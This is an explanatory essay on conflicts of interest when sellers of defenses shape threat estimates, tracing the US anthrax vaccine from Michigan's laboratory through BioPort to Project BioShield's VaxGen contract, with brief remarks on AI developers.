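# Conflicts of Interest When Firms Selling Defenses Help Assess the Threats: From Anthrax Vaccine to AI

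## Why a seller of defenses can distort the estimate of a threat

Governments spend money on protection against harms that have happened rarely or never, such as an anthrax attack on a large city or an AI system that helps someone build a weapon. Before officials can decide what to buy, or what to demand of private companies, they need a threat estimate, which is a judgment of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. People who earn their living from defenses hold much of the knowledge needed to make that judgment. A company that makes a vaccine against a rare germ employs some of the few people who understand the germ, and it sells more vaccine when officials believe an attack is likely. US biodefense, the effort to protect the population from biological attack and epidemics, has had this problem since at least 1998, when a private company took over the anthrax vaccine. The problem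 now also arises with companies that build AI systems, test them and sell protection against them.

This situation is usually called a conflict of interest, and the standard account of it comes from medicine. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term had a clear meaning in law and public policy long before. Thompson (2009) explains in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that the conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgment has actually been distorted. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of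 Interest* treats a finding of conflict as a judgment about the situation, not the person in it, and notes that people can be influenced without being aware of it. Someone with a conflict therefore can't refute the finding by saying that money would never sway her, but the finding doesn't show that she is wrong either.

### From the estimate to the purchase

Public spending on a defense involves four decisions. Officials first estimate the threat. They use that estimate to set a requirement, which is the type and quantity of product the government decides it needs, such as a certain number of doses of a vaccine that takes effect within a certain number of weeks. Then they sign a contract. Later, someone assesses whether the spending made people safer.

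A seller can influence the process at each of these points. While officials are estimating the threat, the seller's scientists can testify, sit on advisory panels and answer the surveys that officials use to set probabilities. When officials write the requirement, a specification that matches one firm's product excludes its rivals before bidding starts, and assuming a larger attack increases the number of doses required. During the purchase, the seller can lobby and negotiate the price, and it has more bargaining power if no other firm can replace it. When officials finally check whether the product works, the seller often holds the test data, and the attack that would provide a real test may never come.

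A seller probably gains the most from influencing the threat estimate, because every later decision depends on it. An official who accepts an inflated estimate in good faith will set too high a requirement and sign too large a contract, even while following every rule.

### What a tenfold disagreement costs

A simple formula shows how much money can hang on the estimate. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, use it to judge US spending against terrorism. The yearly value of a defense is

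p × L × r

where p is the chance of a successful attack in a given year without the defense, L is the loss from that attack, and r is the share of the loss that the defense averts.

Take an attack that would cost $100 billion and a defense that would avert 10% of the damage. If the yearly chance of attack is 0.1%, the defense is worth $10 million a year. If the chance is 1%, it is worth $100 million. Both figures sound small, few officials could say with confidence which is nearer the truth, and the seller's justified revenue differs by a factor of ten. (The formula leaves out any special dread of catastrophe. A government that would pay extra to avoid ruin can reasonably spend more than p × L × r, but the factor of ten remains.)

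Mueller and Stewart also calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a defense to pay for itself. If the defense in the example costs $50 million a year, it breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.5%, or one in 200, so it is worth buying under the high estimate but not the low one. Inflating the estimate matters most when the disputed range includes the break-even point. In other cases it may not change the decision. Mueller and Stewart put the added US spending on homeland security at $75 billion a year and generously assume that it removed 45% of the risk. For a $100 billion attack, raising the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1% increases the yearly benefit from $45 million to $450 million, which is still less than a hundredth of the cost.

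According to a Congressional Research Service analysis that Mueller and Stewart cite, the Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by adding likelihood to vulnerability and consequences rather than multiplying them. Vulnerability and consequences counted for up to 80 points, and the likelihood of attack for up to 20. A target that nobody will ever attack can therefore score 80, while one that terrorists are certain to attack, but whose loss would hardly matter, might score 25. A seller dealing with an agency that works this way can get a threat scored highly by presenting a vivid worst case, without having to argue that an attack is likely.

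### Why the error can last for decades

A government buying a defense against a rare attack learns very little from experience about whether it overpaid, unlike buyers in most markets. If the true yearly chance of attack is 0.1%, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 98%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of twenty such years is still 82%. An official who initially gave the two figures even odds would favor the low one by about 55 to 45 after twenty years without an attack. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 250 years without an attack. Meanwhile, a government that believed the high figure could have spent $2 billion on the defense in the example, where the low figure would have justified $200 million. A single attack would shift the odds tenfold toward the high figure, but that evidence would come too late to be of use.

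A vaccine maker loses no money when an attack it warned of doesn't happen. An insurer, by contrast, loses customers if it overestimates the chance of an attack and has to pay claims if it underestimates it. Mueller and Stewart note that in 2009 the median terrorism premium on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which they infer a yearly chance of attack below one in thirty thousand. That figure may be too low, because federal reinsurance backed the insurers, but the insurers could still lose money by erring in either direction.

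Secrecy makes the estimate harder to check. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents to guide federal investment in biodefense. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, did the work. The assessment was secret until the government declassified portions of it for an outside review. That review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, along with models far more detailed than the data could support. The department replied that it valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

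The assessment also relied on few people. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), explains that the assessment's probabilities were the subjective judgments of dozens of biological weapons experts. There was little else to use, because there was no record of attacks to count. But when a few dozen people supply the numbers, it matters a good deal who employs them. Parnell and colleagues do not accuse anyone of bias, and their worry was that the assessment understated the danger. The experts had assigned probabilities to a terrorist's choice of target and germ as if these were chance events like earthquakes, when terrorists choose the combination that suits them. The model then multiplied these small probabilities together until the estimated risk was close to zero. Parnell and colleagues argue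 that the same method would have led analysts to dismiss the risk of the September 11 attacks as insignificant.

Medicine has a similar conflict of interest, and researchers have been able to count the financial ties. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined the panels that define common conditions such as high blood pressure. A wider definition means more patients and more sales, much as a higher threat estimate means more vaccine doses. A later article, *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, reports that the panels commonly widened definitions and that few reported on the harms of doing so. It also reports that, where panels published disclosures, about 75% of members had multiple ties to drug companies in the field. The study looked at a single point in time, so it cannot show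 that the ties caused the widening, and earlier diagnosis does help some patients.

Politicians also face unequal blame, a point Mueller and Stewart take from the journalist James Fallows. A politician who backed more protection can say that it worked if no attack follows, or that it should have gone further if one does. A politician who resisted the spending can never prove the resistance right, and will be blamed for any attack. "It's always safer to predict the worst," said Michael Sheehan, a former New York City counterterrorism official whom they also quote.

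Mueller and Stewart themselves think politicians overrate this danger. Ronald Reagan withdrew US troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 Marines in 1983 and won reelection the next year. Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionally far less on homeland security than the United States, with no visible political harm to the officials responsible. Their point is fair, but these cases show voters accepting restraint in general. They are weaker evidence of how voters would treat an official who turned down a specific vaccine that victims turned out to need, and a vaccine seller can exploit officials' fear of being blamed for such a decision.

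Thompson writes that a conflict of interest is worse when the financial interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the expert has wide discretion and little accountability. These criteria fit threat assessment by sellers of defenses uncomfortably well. Someone estimating the risk of a rare attack has almost unlimited discretion and is hard to hold to account, because the facts needed to check the estimate are secret or will not be known for decades.

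### Which way each interest pulls

A seller of defenses would gain from what foreign policy scholars call threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, take as their baseline a definition of it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify." People can inflate a threat without lying. Thrall and Cramer describe motivated bias, in which people protect their egos and past decisions by believing what suits them, and so sincerely think they are serving the nation. An executive who has spent ten years on an anthrax drug could easily have this bias. Threat inflation is not limited to sellers. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long tradition in both US parties of persuading through fear, with China and climate change as examples.

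The definition's weakness is that it requires someone to supply a disinterested analysis. Realist scholars, who explain state behavior by the insecurity of states, doubt that anyone can. As Thrall and Cramer report their view, what looks like inflation is mostly honest disagreement about worst cases under deep uncertainty, and the high estimate looks unreasonable only in hindsight. If they are right, a seller's high estimate is not enough to prove distortion. One would also want to know whether people with no stake gave much lower estimates from the same evidence.

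The maker of a risky product has the opposite incentive, because a low estimate of the risk helps it avoid regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. The error to watch for is therefore risk understatement, which means presenting a product or activity as safer than the evidence supports. Tobacco is a familiar example. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine* recounts how the heads of the leading US cigarette companies met with a public relations executive at a New York hotel in December 1953 to confront the medical research that threatened their sales.

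The seller of a defense gains from high estimates of p and L in the formula, while the maker of a risky product gains from low ones. Both gain from a high estimate of r, which makes the seller's product and the maker's safeguards look effective. A firm that makes the risky product and also sells protection has reasons to push p and L in both directions. AI developers that warn of the dangers of advanced AI while selling it are in this position. Such a firm might rate the danger of the technology as high and the danger of its own version as low. Both claims can be true, but both also help its business, so it matters whether a given estimate is about the technology in general or the firm's own version.

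### When influence becomes capture

A public body is captured when its decisions come to serve the firms it buys from or regulates. Capture is a condition of the body itself, whereas a conflict of interest is a risk, and threat inflation and risk understatement are errors. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who held in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One of his main examples was the United States' limit on oil imports, which was officially justified by the need for enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion a year or more. He pointed out that a tariff would have served defense more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the proceeds. The danger of a wartime shortage may have been real, but Stigler saw the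 industry's influence in the choice of import limits over a tariff.

*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and a ProMarket essay fifty years later said that he "overclaims." Carpenter and Moss ask for much more proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or made a profit is not enough. As a caution, they cite an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come around to the railroads'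 view. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture ever since, although it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They describe a "corrosive" kind too, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, as a maker of a risky product would want. Carpenter and Moss wrote about regulators, but their tests also apply to an agency that buys defenses. A seller would want the agency to set a requirement larger than the threat warrants, or one that only the seller's product can meet.

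### The case for listening to the seller

The people who know a threat best often work on defenses against it, and their warnings may be right. Someone who studies smallpox and concludes that an attack is a real danger has good reason to go and work on a smallpox vaccine. An outsider who then attributes the expert's alarm to a vaccine company's salary has the causation backwards. Their expertise can also be irreplaceable. Thompson, who wants strict rules, grants that letting the discoverer and patent holder of a new treatment help design its clinical trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results. Critics of the estimates can also consider the danger serious. Parnell and colleagues strongly criticized the official bioterrorism assessment, but still called the threat significant and the technical barriers to an attack surmountable even for small groups.

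Distrusting the seller can also lead to a bad estimate. Suppose a seller puts the yearly chance of attack at 1%, and an official who knows about the seller's stake lowers it to 0.1%. If the seller was right, the government will now spend up to $10 million a year on a defense worth $100 million. Disclosing the stake does not tell the official how much to discount the estimate, which is one reason to agree with Thompson that disclosure is usually not enough. He would rather keep the conflicted expert but narrow the job, so that a patent holder might advise on dosage while someone else runs the trial. For a threat estimate, the vaccine maker's scientists could explain how the germ spreads and what an attacker would need, while people with nothing to sell choose the probability of attack. A government may not find enough such people in a field where a few dozen experts supply the numbers, though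 this will vary from one threat to the next.

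## The anthrax vaccine passes to a private company, 1990s to 2001

Anthrax is a disease of grazing animals that occasionally infects people. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, can survive in soil for decades as a spore, a tough dormant form. People usually catch it through a cut while handling wool, hides or hair, and less often by eating contaminated meat or breathing in spores. The inhaled form is the deadliest and the one an attacker would try to cause. According to *Anthrax* (2006), testimony from Congress's audit agency, GAO, nobody has reported the disease spreading from person to person. Inhaled spores travel from the lungs to nearby lymph nodes, where they turn into growing bacteria that release toxins into the blood. These bacteria form new spores only when they meet air outside the body, so patients do not cough spores onto others. Antibiotics can treat the disease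 if doctors start them early.

Natural human cases of anthrax are rare in the United States, so case counts do not show who is at risk as they do for a contagious disease such as measles. The anthrax vaccine also protects only the person who receives it, whereas a measles vaccination helps protect other people too. Beyond a small group of workers, demand for the anthrax vaccine therefore depends almost entirely on estimates of how likely an attack is.

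Scientists developed the US anthrax vaccine in the 1950s, and a 1962 study of mill workers provided the main human evidence for it. In 1970 the federal government licensed the state of Michigan to make it. The House Committee on Government Reform's *The Department of Defense Anthrax Vaccine Immunization Program* (2000) reports that only 100 to 300 civilians a year received the vaccine, mostly veterinarians, laboratory workers and livestock handlers. They were supposed to get six injections over 18 months and then a yearly booster. In 1985 an expert panel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the vaccine worked against anthrax of the skin but that there was too little data on the inhaled form. The panel recommended the vaccine for a limited population at high risk. During the Gulf War of 1991, up to 150,000 US troops received one or two doses.

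### The decision to vaccinate the whole force

On December 15, 1997, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced that the military would vaccinate everyone on active duty. Including reserves, the program was to reach 2.4 million people. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had identified anthrax as a major threat to the troops, and Cohen called it "a clear and present danger." The Pentagon argued that anthrax was easy to produce and turn into a weapon, and 99% lethal to unprotected people.

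Officials supported this by counting hostile or capable countries. Cohen cited at least seven potential adversaries that had worked on anthrax as a weapon, while other statements cited more than ten countries that had or were developing some biological weapons capability. The unclassified list of ten included Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which was likely to attack US troops. Iraq was much better evidence, because in 1995 it had admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had produced 8,000 liters of anthrax and claimed to have loaded 6,000 liters into weapons.

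The House Committee on Government Reform accepted that the danger was real, but its majority concluded that the threat was "tactically limited and regional" and did not justify vaccinating the whole force. The majority argued that a threat requires an enemy with both the ability and the intention to attack, while most public statements described only how vulnerable the troops were. The Pentagon's briefing slides listed confirmed anthrax weapons only in Southwest Asia and rated Saddam Hussein unlikely to use them unless the regime's survival was at stake. A GAO witness testified that the nature and size of the threat had not changed since 1990. As late as September 1997, a Pentagon memorandum had recommended vaccinating the total force only as a contingency, if the threat changed or the vaccine factory solved its problems.

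Ten Democrats on the committee dissented. They agreed that the program was vulnerable to shortages and price increases, but pointed out that the majority had seen no classified intelligence and so had no basis for overruling the Pentagon on the likelihood of an attack. That objection is fair, but it leaves the estimate to the department running the program, which by then had little reason to look for flaws in the estimate. One of Cohen's conditions for starting the program was a review by an independent medical expert. The Pentagon chose Gerard Burrow of Yale, who judged that the vaccine appeared safe and was the best protection available. Burrow later told the committee that he had "no expertise in Anthrax" and no access to classified information.

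None of these records shows a vaccine company shaping the threat estimate. When Cohen gave the order, a state agency still made the vaccine, and the company that would buy the laboratory did not yet exist. Any exaggeration came from officials, who feared mass casualties and had only one licensed vaccine to offer.

The vaccine itself was also in dispute. GAO witnesses said that nobody had studied its long-term safety and that women reported reactions at twice the rate of men. Several hundred service members refused the shots, and some were disciplined or left the military. The FDA replied that the vaccine was safe and effective and that using it against inhaled anthrax was consistent with its label. In 2002 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which had no stake in the program, largely agreed with the FDA, finding the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax and reasonably safe. The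 critics had a stronger case about the vaccine's supply than about its safety or effectiveness.

### The sale to BioPort

Michigan had decided in December 1995 to sell its laboratory in Lansing. *Contract Management* (Rodrigues 1999), testimony by a GAO director, puts the laboratory's operating losses at $0.9 million in 1993 and $6.6 million in 1996. FDA inspectors found many deficiencies in November 1996, and in March 1997 the agency warned that it intended to revoke the laboratory's licenses. The state put the laboratory up for sale in July 1997. Five months later, Cohen's order completely changed its prospects, because giving six doses each to 2.4 million people would require more than 14 million doses.

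BioPort, a company formed in May 1998 and later renamed Emergent BioSolutions, bought the laboratory that September for about $25 million. It paid $3.25 million in cash, owed the state $12.15 million in notes, and took on $9.6 million in other obligations, including a share of future sales. Since 1988, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth about $112 million, counting options, to keep the factory viable. The Army agreed to cover the maker's liability if the vaccine harmed people or failed to protect them.

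BioPort's largest shareholder was a firm called Intervac, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's audit *Contracting for Anthrax Vaccine* (2000). Intervac's owners were BioPort's chief executive, Fuad El-Hibri; Nancy El-Hibri; a holding company belonging to Fuad El-Hibri's father; and retired Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon blacked out the size of each stake when it released the audit. Fuad El-Hibri, who had earlier helped sell a British anthrax vaccine, told Congress that Crowe was an old family friend with a deep concern for the troops.

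Crowe's part in the company looked bad, since an investor with such connections could be useful to a firm that sold to the Pentagon. But Crowe had left the chairmanship in 1989, eight years before Cohen's order, and the congressional and audit records describe no intervention by Crowe in the program or the sale. David Oliver, a senior Pentagon purchasing official, testified about the sale at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, published as *Department of Defense's Sole-Source Anthrax Vaccine Procurement* (1999). Oliver said that two bidders had offered nearly the same amount and that there was no sign of improper Pentagon involvement, though the department had "provided encouragement" to Michigan's governor. Oliver was defending his own department's program, so his testimony is not disinterested. Still, by Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, having a well-connected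 shareholder is evidence only of a motive.

Eleven days after the purchase, the Army gave BioPort a new contract. The Defense Department expected about 8.7 million doses for $29.4 million, or $3.38 a dose, according to *Defense Anthrax Vaccine Contracting* (Lieberman, 2000), testimony from the Pentagon inspector general's office. BioPort had, in El-Hibri's words, "only one key customer, DOD, and one key product, anthrax vaccine."

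### The rescues

The factory had closed for renovation in early 1998 and reopened in May 1999, about five months late. By June BioPort was running out of cash. It asked the Army for an advance, a higher price and permission to deliver fewer doses. According to Lieberman, the Army agreed in August to relief worth a net $24.1 million, including an interest-free advance of $18.7 million. The price for the first option year of the contract rose from $4.36 to $10.64 a dose, and for the second from $2.26 to $10.64. The number of doses over the two years fell from 7.9 million to 4.6 million, but on those figures the total price rose from about $23 million to about $49 million.

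BioPort and its critics explained the collapse differently. El-Hibri blamed the state's failure to track costs, the late renovation, tougher FDA demands and a civilian market that hadn't appeared. Rodrigues blamed an "overly optimistic business plan," and added that Pentagon auditors considered BioPort's accounting inadequate and its proposed new price overstated. Oliver thought neither side had known what a dose cost. A government estimate from the time of the contract had put the cost at $7.50, and an earlier study for Oliver's office had put the price at more than $12. At $3.50 a dose, Oliver said, "it is tough to make up that difference on volume." So the original price was probably too low, and part of the increase corrected it. Nothing in the hearing or the audits shows that BioPort planned to start with a low price and raise it later, though that strategy can suit a seller that expects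 to be irreplaceable by then.

Christopher Shays, the Republican who chaired the hearing, saw that the threat estimate weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position, because the more essential officials said the vaccine was, the more certain BioPort could be that they would pay. Rodrigues replied that the relationship was a "mutual dependency," since BioPort would go out of business if the Pentagon stopped buying, but conceded that the Pentagon would then lose its only source. An official who believed that anthrax was the gravest biological threat to the troops would be unlikely to risk that to save a few dollars a dose.

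The Pentagon had helped create this dependence. After the Gulf War it considered and rejected other production sites. It also decided against pushing hard for a newer type of vaccine that other firms could have made more easily, because development would take six to eight years and might cost a great deal. The House Committee on Government Reform called the resulting case for a single supplier "self-validating" because the largest customer's decision to deal with only one producer was the reason there was only one. Even Rodrigues, a critic of the contract, doubted that sales would justify a second source on economic grounds, and the Pentagon would have had to pay for a second factory as insurance.

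The money did not fix the factory, and when FDA inspectors returned in November 1999, they found more than 40 deficiencies. BioPort could not release any vaccine it had made since reopening. Of 31 older lots that the Pentagon had ordered retested, 18 were still unavailable in July 1999. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General concluded that the Army had acted lawfully in granting the relief, but noted that the advance was larger than BioPort had requested and that some of the company's later spending was inappropriate for a firm in its condition.

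GAO's *Contract Management* (2000), further testimony from that April, reports that the Pentagon added almost $12 million in aid in February and returned $7.4 million that BioPort had already repaid. In March it asked the company to stop production and concentrate on winning FDA approval, and it planned more aid to replace the lost income. But a company spokesperson quoted in California Healthline's *ANTHRAX*, a news digest also from April, foresaw no "financial difficulties going forward." In July, the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee told a hearing that Cohen had slowed the vaccinations that week as usable vaccine ran short.

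BioPort's documented errors up to this point were about its own capabilities. The company overestimated how quickly, how cheaply and in what quantity it could produce vaccine. In the formula p × L × r, it was too optimistic about r, the share of the harm that its product would avert, because vaccine that cannot be released does not avert any harm.

### The letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010, after more than eight years, and concluded that Bruce Ivins had prepared and mailed the letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He had died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges. The case never went to trial,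 and Ivins's lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

The department alleged that Ivins, who had spent some twenty years on anthrax vaccines, saw an attack as a way to revive a program that was failing amid problems with the vaccine's potency and complaints about its safety. Investigators did not accuse BioPort of any part in the crime. Rempfer (2009), in *Anthrax Vaccine as a Component of the Strategic National Stockpile*, cites the FBI's view that the vaccine's troubles possibly prompted the letters. Rempfer is an interested party, because the alleged motive strengthens the case against the vaccine and he, an Air National Guard pilot, had testified to Congress against the vaccination program in 1999.

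A National Academies committee reviewed the laboratory science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. It found that the spores in the letters were genetically consistent with those in a flask that Ivins kept, but that the Justice Department had overstated this link. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department answered that its case had never depended on the science alone, and pointed to other evidence such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

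If the department was right, the letters showed that a skilled person with access to a defensive research laboratory could kill with very little material. That was weak evidence for the estimate behind Cohen's order, which concerned hostile states attacking troops abroad. But in October 2001 officials did not yet know who had sent the letters, and they had to act on the possibility of more attacks.

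The letters created civilian demand for a vaccine that the Pentagon had been buying for soldiers. Salon's *The anthrax vaccine scandal* (2001) reported that each new infection increased the pressure on the Pentagon and the FDA to let BioPort ship vaccine again. On October 23, 2001, while people were still being infected and the FDA had not yet approved BioPort's renovated factory, the company's chief executive, by then Robert Kramer, told a Senate subcommittee that the price of about $11 a dose was likely to rise, according to the Pink Sheet's *BioPort Anthrax Vaccine Cost To DoD Could Increase, CEO Says* (2001). The FDA approved the factory in January 2002, and the government later added the vaccine to the federal stockpile of emergency medical supplies while also seeking a replacement for it.

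## Project BioShield and its first anthrax contract, 2001 to 2006

After the anthrax letters, federal officials wanted countermeasures that no company had much reason to develop. (A countermeasure is a drug, vaccine or device that protects people from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, or from a disease outbreak.) The government was the one likely customer for a treatment for a disease that almost nobody catches, and a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one without knowing whether the government would buy it. Drug industry representatives blamed the shortage of countermeasures on this missing market, according to *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 overview by the Congressional Research Service. They stood to gain from that explanation, because the obvious remedy was a federal promise to buy. But BioPort's experience supported their claim,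 since the civilian sales it had counted on in the 1990s never came.

President George W. Bush proposed such a promise, called Project BioShield, in the 2003 State of the Union address. The administration asked for permanent funding with no fixed limit, to spend at the president's discretion. Congress instead provided $5.593 billion for the ten years through 2013, according to *Project BioShield*, a legislative history by the Congressional Research Service. Congress approved the money in October 2003 and set most of the rules for spending it through the Project BioShield Act of July 2004.

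### From a threat to a purchase

Under the Act, *Public Law 108–276* (2004), the Secretary of Homeland Security first assesses dangerous agents and decides which of them present a threat to the US population "sufficient to affect national security." This finding is called a material threat determination, and without it the government cannot spend BioShield money on a countermeasure. A 2007 report by the Congressional Research Service, also titled *Project BioShield*, says that the department consulted 30 to 40 experts for each assessment. The determination is a yes-or-no finding that does not rank agents or oblige anyone to buy anything. The department issued the first four, including one for anthrax, around the time the Act passed, and nine more in September 2006, including one for drug-resistant anthrax.

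The secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then assesses how exposure to the agent would affect public health and decides whether the country needs a countermeasure. If so, HHS looks for a suitable product and sets the requirement, including the number of doses. It must also consider whether a manufacturer could deliver that quantity within eight years and whether the product has any other significant market. In the program's first years, a committee of officials from HHS, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and other bodies advised on these decisions.

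The two secretaries then jointly ask the president to approve the purchase. Bush gave this approval power to the White House budget director on October 21, 2004, according to an HHS web page, *Project BioShield Funding*. Congress receives a notice explaining each approval, including, where possible, which suppliers the departments rejected and why. Finally, HHS negotiates a contract and pays only when the company delivers a usable product. The Act allowed one exception, an advance of up to 10% of the contract's value, which the company had to repay if it failed to perform.

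The Congressional Research Service distinguishes market risk, the chance that nobody will buy a successful product, from development risk, the chance that the product will fail before it is finished. BioShield largely removed market risk by fixing a quantity and a price in advance, but it left development risk with the company.

Secrecy was greatest at the start. The Act directed Homeland Security to use all relevant intelligence, however highly classified, so an outsider could learn that anthrax had received a determination but could not check the evidence for it. The Act gave companies no formal part in this step. They had more opportunities once HHS began to plan a purchase. HHS published requests for information, which asked manufacturers what they could make and how soon, and sometimes circulated draft tenders for comment. Stewart Simonson, the HHS official in charge of the program,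 told a Senate subcommittee that these requests were "a key tool for HHS to dialogue with industry partners" (Simonson 2005, *BioShield*). Companies could also lobby Congress and testify there. BioPort's chief executive, Robert Kramer, testified at a House hearing in July 2005 (House Committee on Government Reform 2005, *One Year Later*).

### Three cities, 25 million people

The first large purchase was to be a new anthrax vaccine. BioPort's existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses and worked too slowly to be well suited to people who had just breathed in spores. The Institute of Medicine committee that found it effective in 2002 also wrote that the country urgently needed a more modern one. Army scientists had already developed a candidate containing a purified, genetically engineered copy of a single anthrax protein, protective antigen, which prompts the body to make antibodies that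 neutralize the bacterium's toxins. Researchers hoped that three doses would be enough. In 2002 and 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the government's main funder of research on infections, paid VaxGen, a small firm in Brisbane, California, and Avecia, of Manchester, England, to develop it.

In late 2003, officials decided how much anthrax vaccine to buy. *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, summarizes a 2007 Los Angeles Times investigation of the purchase. Officials had imagined simultaneous attacks on New York, Los Angeles and Washington. Simonson testified that an interagency process had defined the need as initial protection for up to 25 million people. At three doses each, that meant an order of 75 million doses, worth $877.5 million at the contract price of $11.70 a dose.

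When the government opened the bidding in March 2004, it wanted three times as many doses as it had first planned, CBS News reported. A news digest from the same month, California Healthline's *Federal Government To Purchase 75 Million Doses of Experimental Anthrax Vaccine*, described the supply as enough for everyone in the New York and Washington metropolitan areas, with no mention of Los Angeles. Every additional million people in such a scenario added three million doses, or $35.1 million, to the order.

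The basis for the requirement of 75 million doses is disputed. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Project Bioshield* (2007) that the requirement was "not based on objective data." HHS replied that it had set the requirement after modeling the medical consequences of an attack and consulting public health experts. Even if HHS is right, a model of consequences assumes that the attack happens. In the formula p × L × r, the three-city scenario is an estimate of L, the loss. Officials did weigh the credibility and immediacy of threats when they chose which agents to address first, but they did not cite the likelihood of three simultaneous attacks as a factor when they explained the 75 million doses.

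Some outside experts thought the purchase was excessive. David Ozonoff, a public health professor at Boston University, called the number of doses "wildly out of proportion to any possible threat from anthrax" in a Newsday investigation that also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. He pointed to studies showing that antibiotics were the most effective treatment. Hillel Cohen, an epidemiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, considered the danger small because anthrax is technically hard to turn into a weapon. Simonson defended the purchase by arguing that governments had already made anthrax weapons, that the letters had demonstrated the threat, and that spores released over a city could kill on the scale of smallpox. HHS agreed that antibiotics were the first defense, and it had tens of millions of courses in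 the federal stockpile. It wanted the vaccine as a second defense that might shorten the recommended 60 days of antibiotics and let people move back into a contaminated city.

These arguments support having some vaccine, but they don't show why enough for 25 million people was the right amount. The public accounts don't attribute the three-city scenario or the 25 million figure to any company. Officials seem to have reached the high number themselves, as with the Pentagon's decision in 1997. Companies did, however, influence the schedule. HHS told GAO that it had used replies to a 2003 request for information when it wrote the tender, and that companies had indicated in those replies that the timeline was achievable. A manufacturer hoping to win the order had an obvious reason to answer that way.

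### What went wrong at VaxGen

HHS announced on November 4, 2004 that VaxGen had won the contract, the first under BioShield. Four manufacturers had bid. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, no large drug company bid because the contract was too risky. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years at a fixed price. HHS chose that deadline, although the Act allowed up to eight years.

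VaxGen was still at least a year from completing a phase 2 trial of its vaccine. Phase 2 normally follows a phase 1 trial, which tests safety in a few healthy volunteers, and gives the vaccine to more people to help settle the dose and the timing of injections. The company also had not finished showing that the vaccine was stable, meaning that it would stay safe and potent in storage, which is essential for something that may sit in a warehouse for years. NIAID officials told GAO they thought it was too early for a BioShield purchase. Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, defended the general approach when the bidding opened, telling CBS News that "you can't wait until you get all the data in" before making decisions about emergency stockpiles.

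An HHS official put the chance of success at 80% to 90% when the department awarded the contract, while a key VaxGen official told GAO that the company had put it at 10% to 15%. HHS had no objective tool for judging how mature the product was. Because r in the formula depends on whether the product works at all, the purchase was worth almost seven times as much at the midpoint of HHS's range as at the midpoint of VaxGen's. A frank answer from the company or an outside expert's opinion of the manufacturing plan could have settled the disagreement without secret intelligence.

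HHS maintained that its technical evaluation had been rigorous, that bidders had to assess their own capabilities honestly, and that VaxGen's plans had projected success. VaxGen officials said they had counted on HHS to be flexible about the deadline. If both accounts are accurate, the company submitted a schedule it did not expect to meet. It may have had little choice about the terms. VaxGen told BioWorld, a trade publication, that it had objected strenuously but that a company of its size could not argue, and "it was basically, Take it or leave it." Still, as with BioPort's early contract, the seller's most damaging error was about its own ability to deliver.

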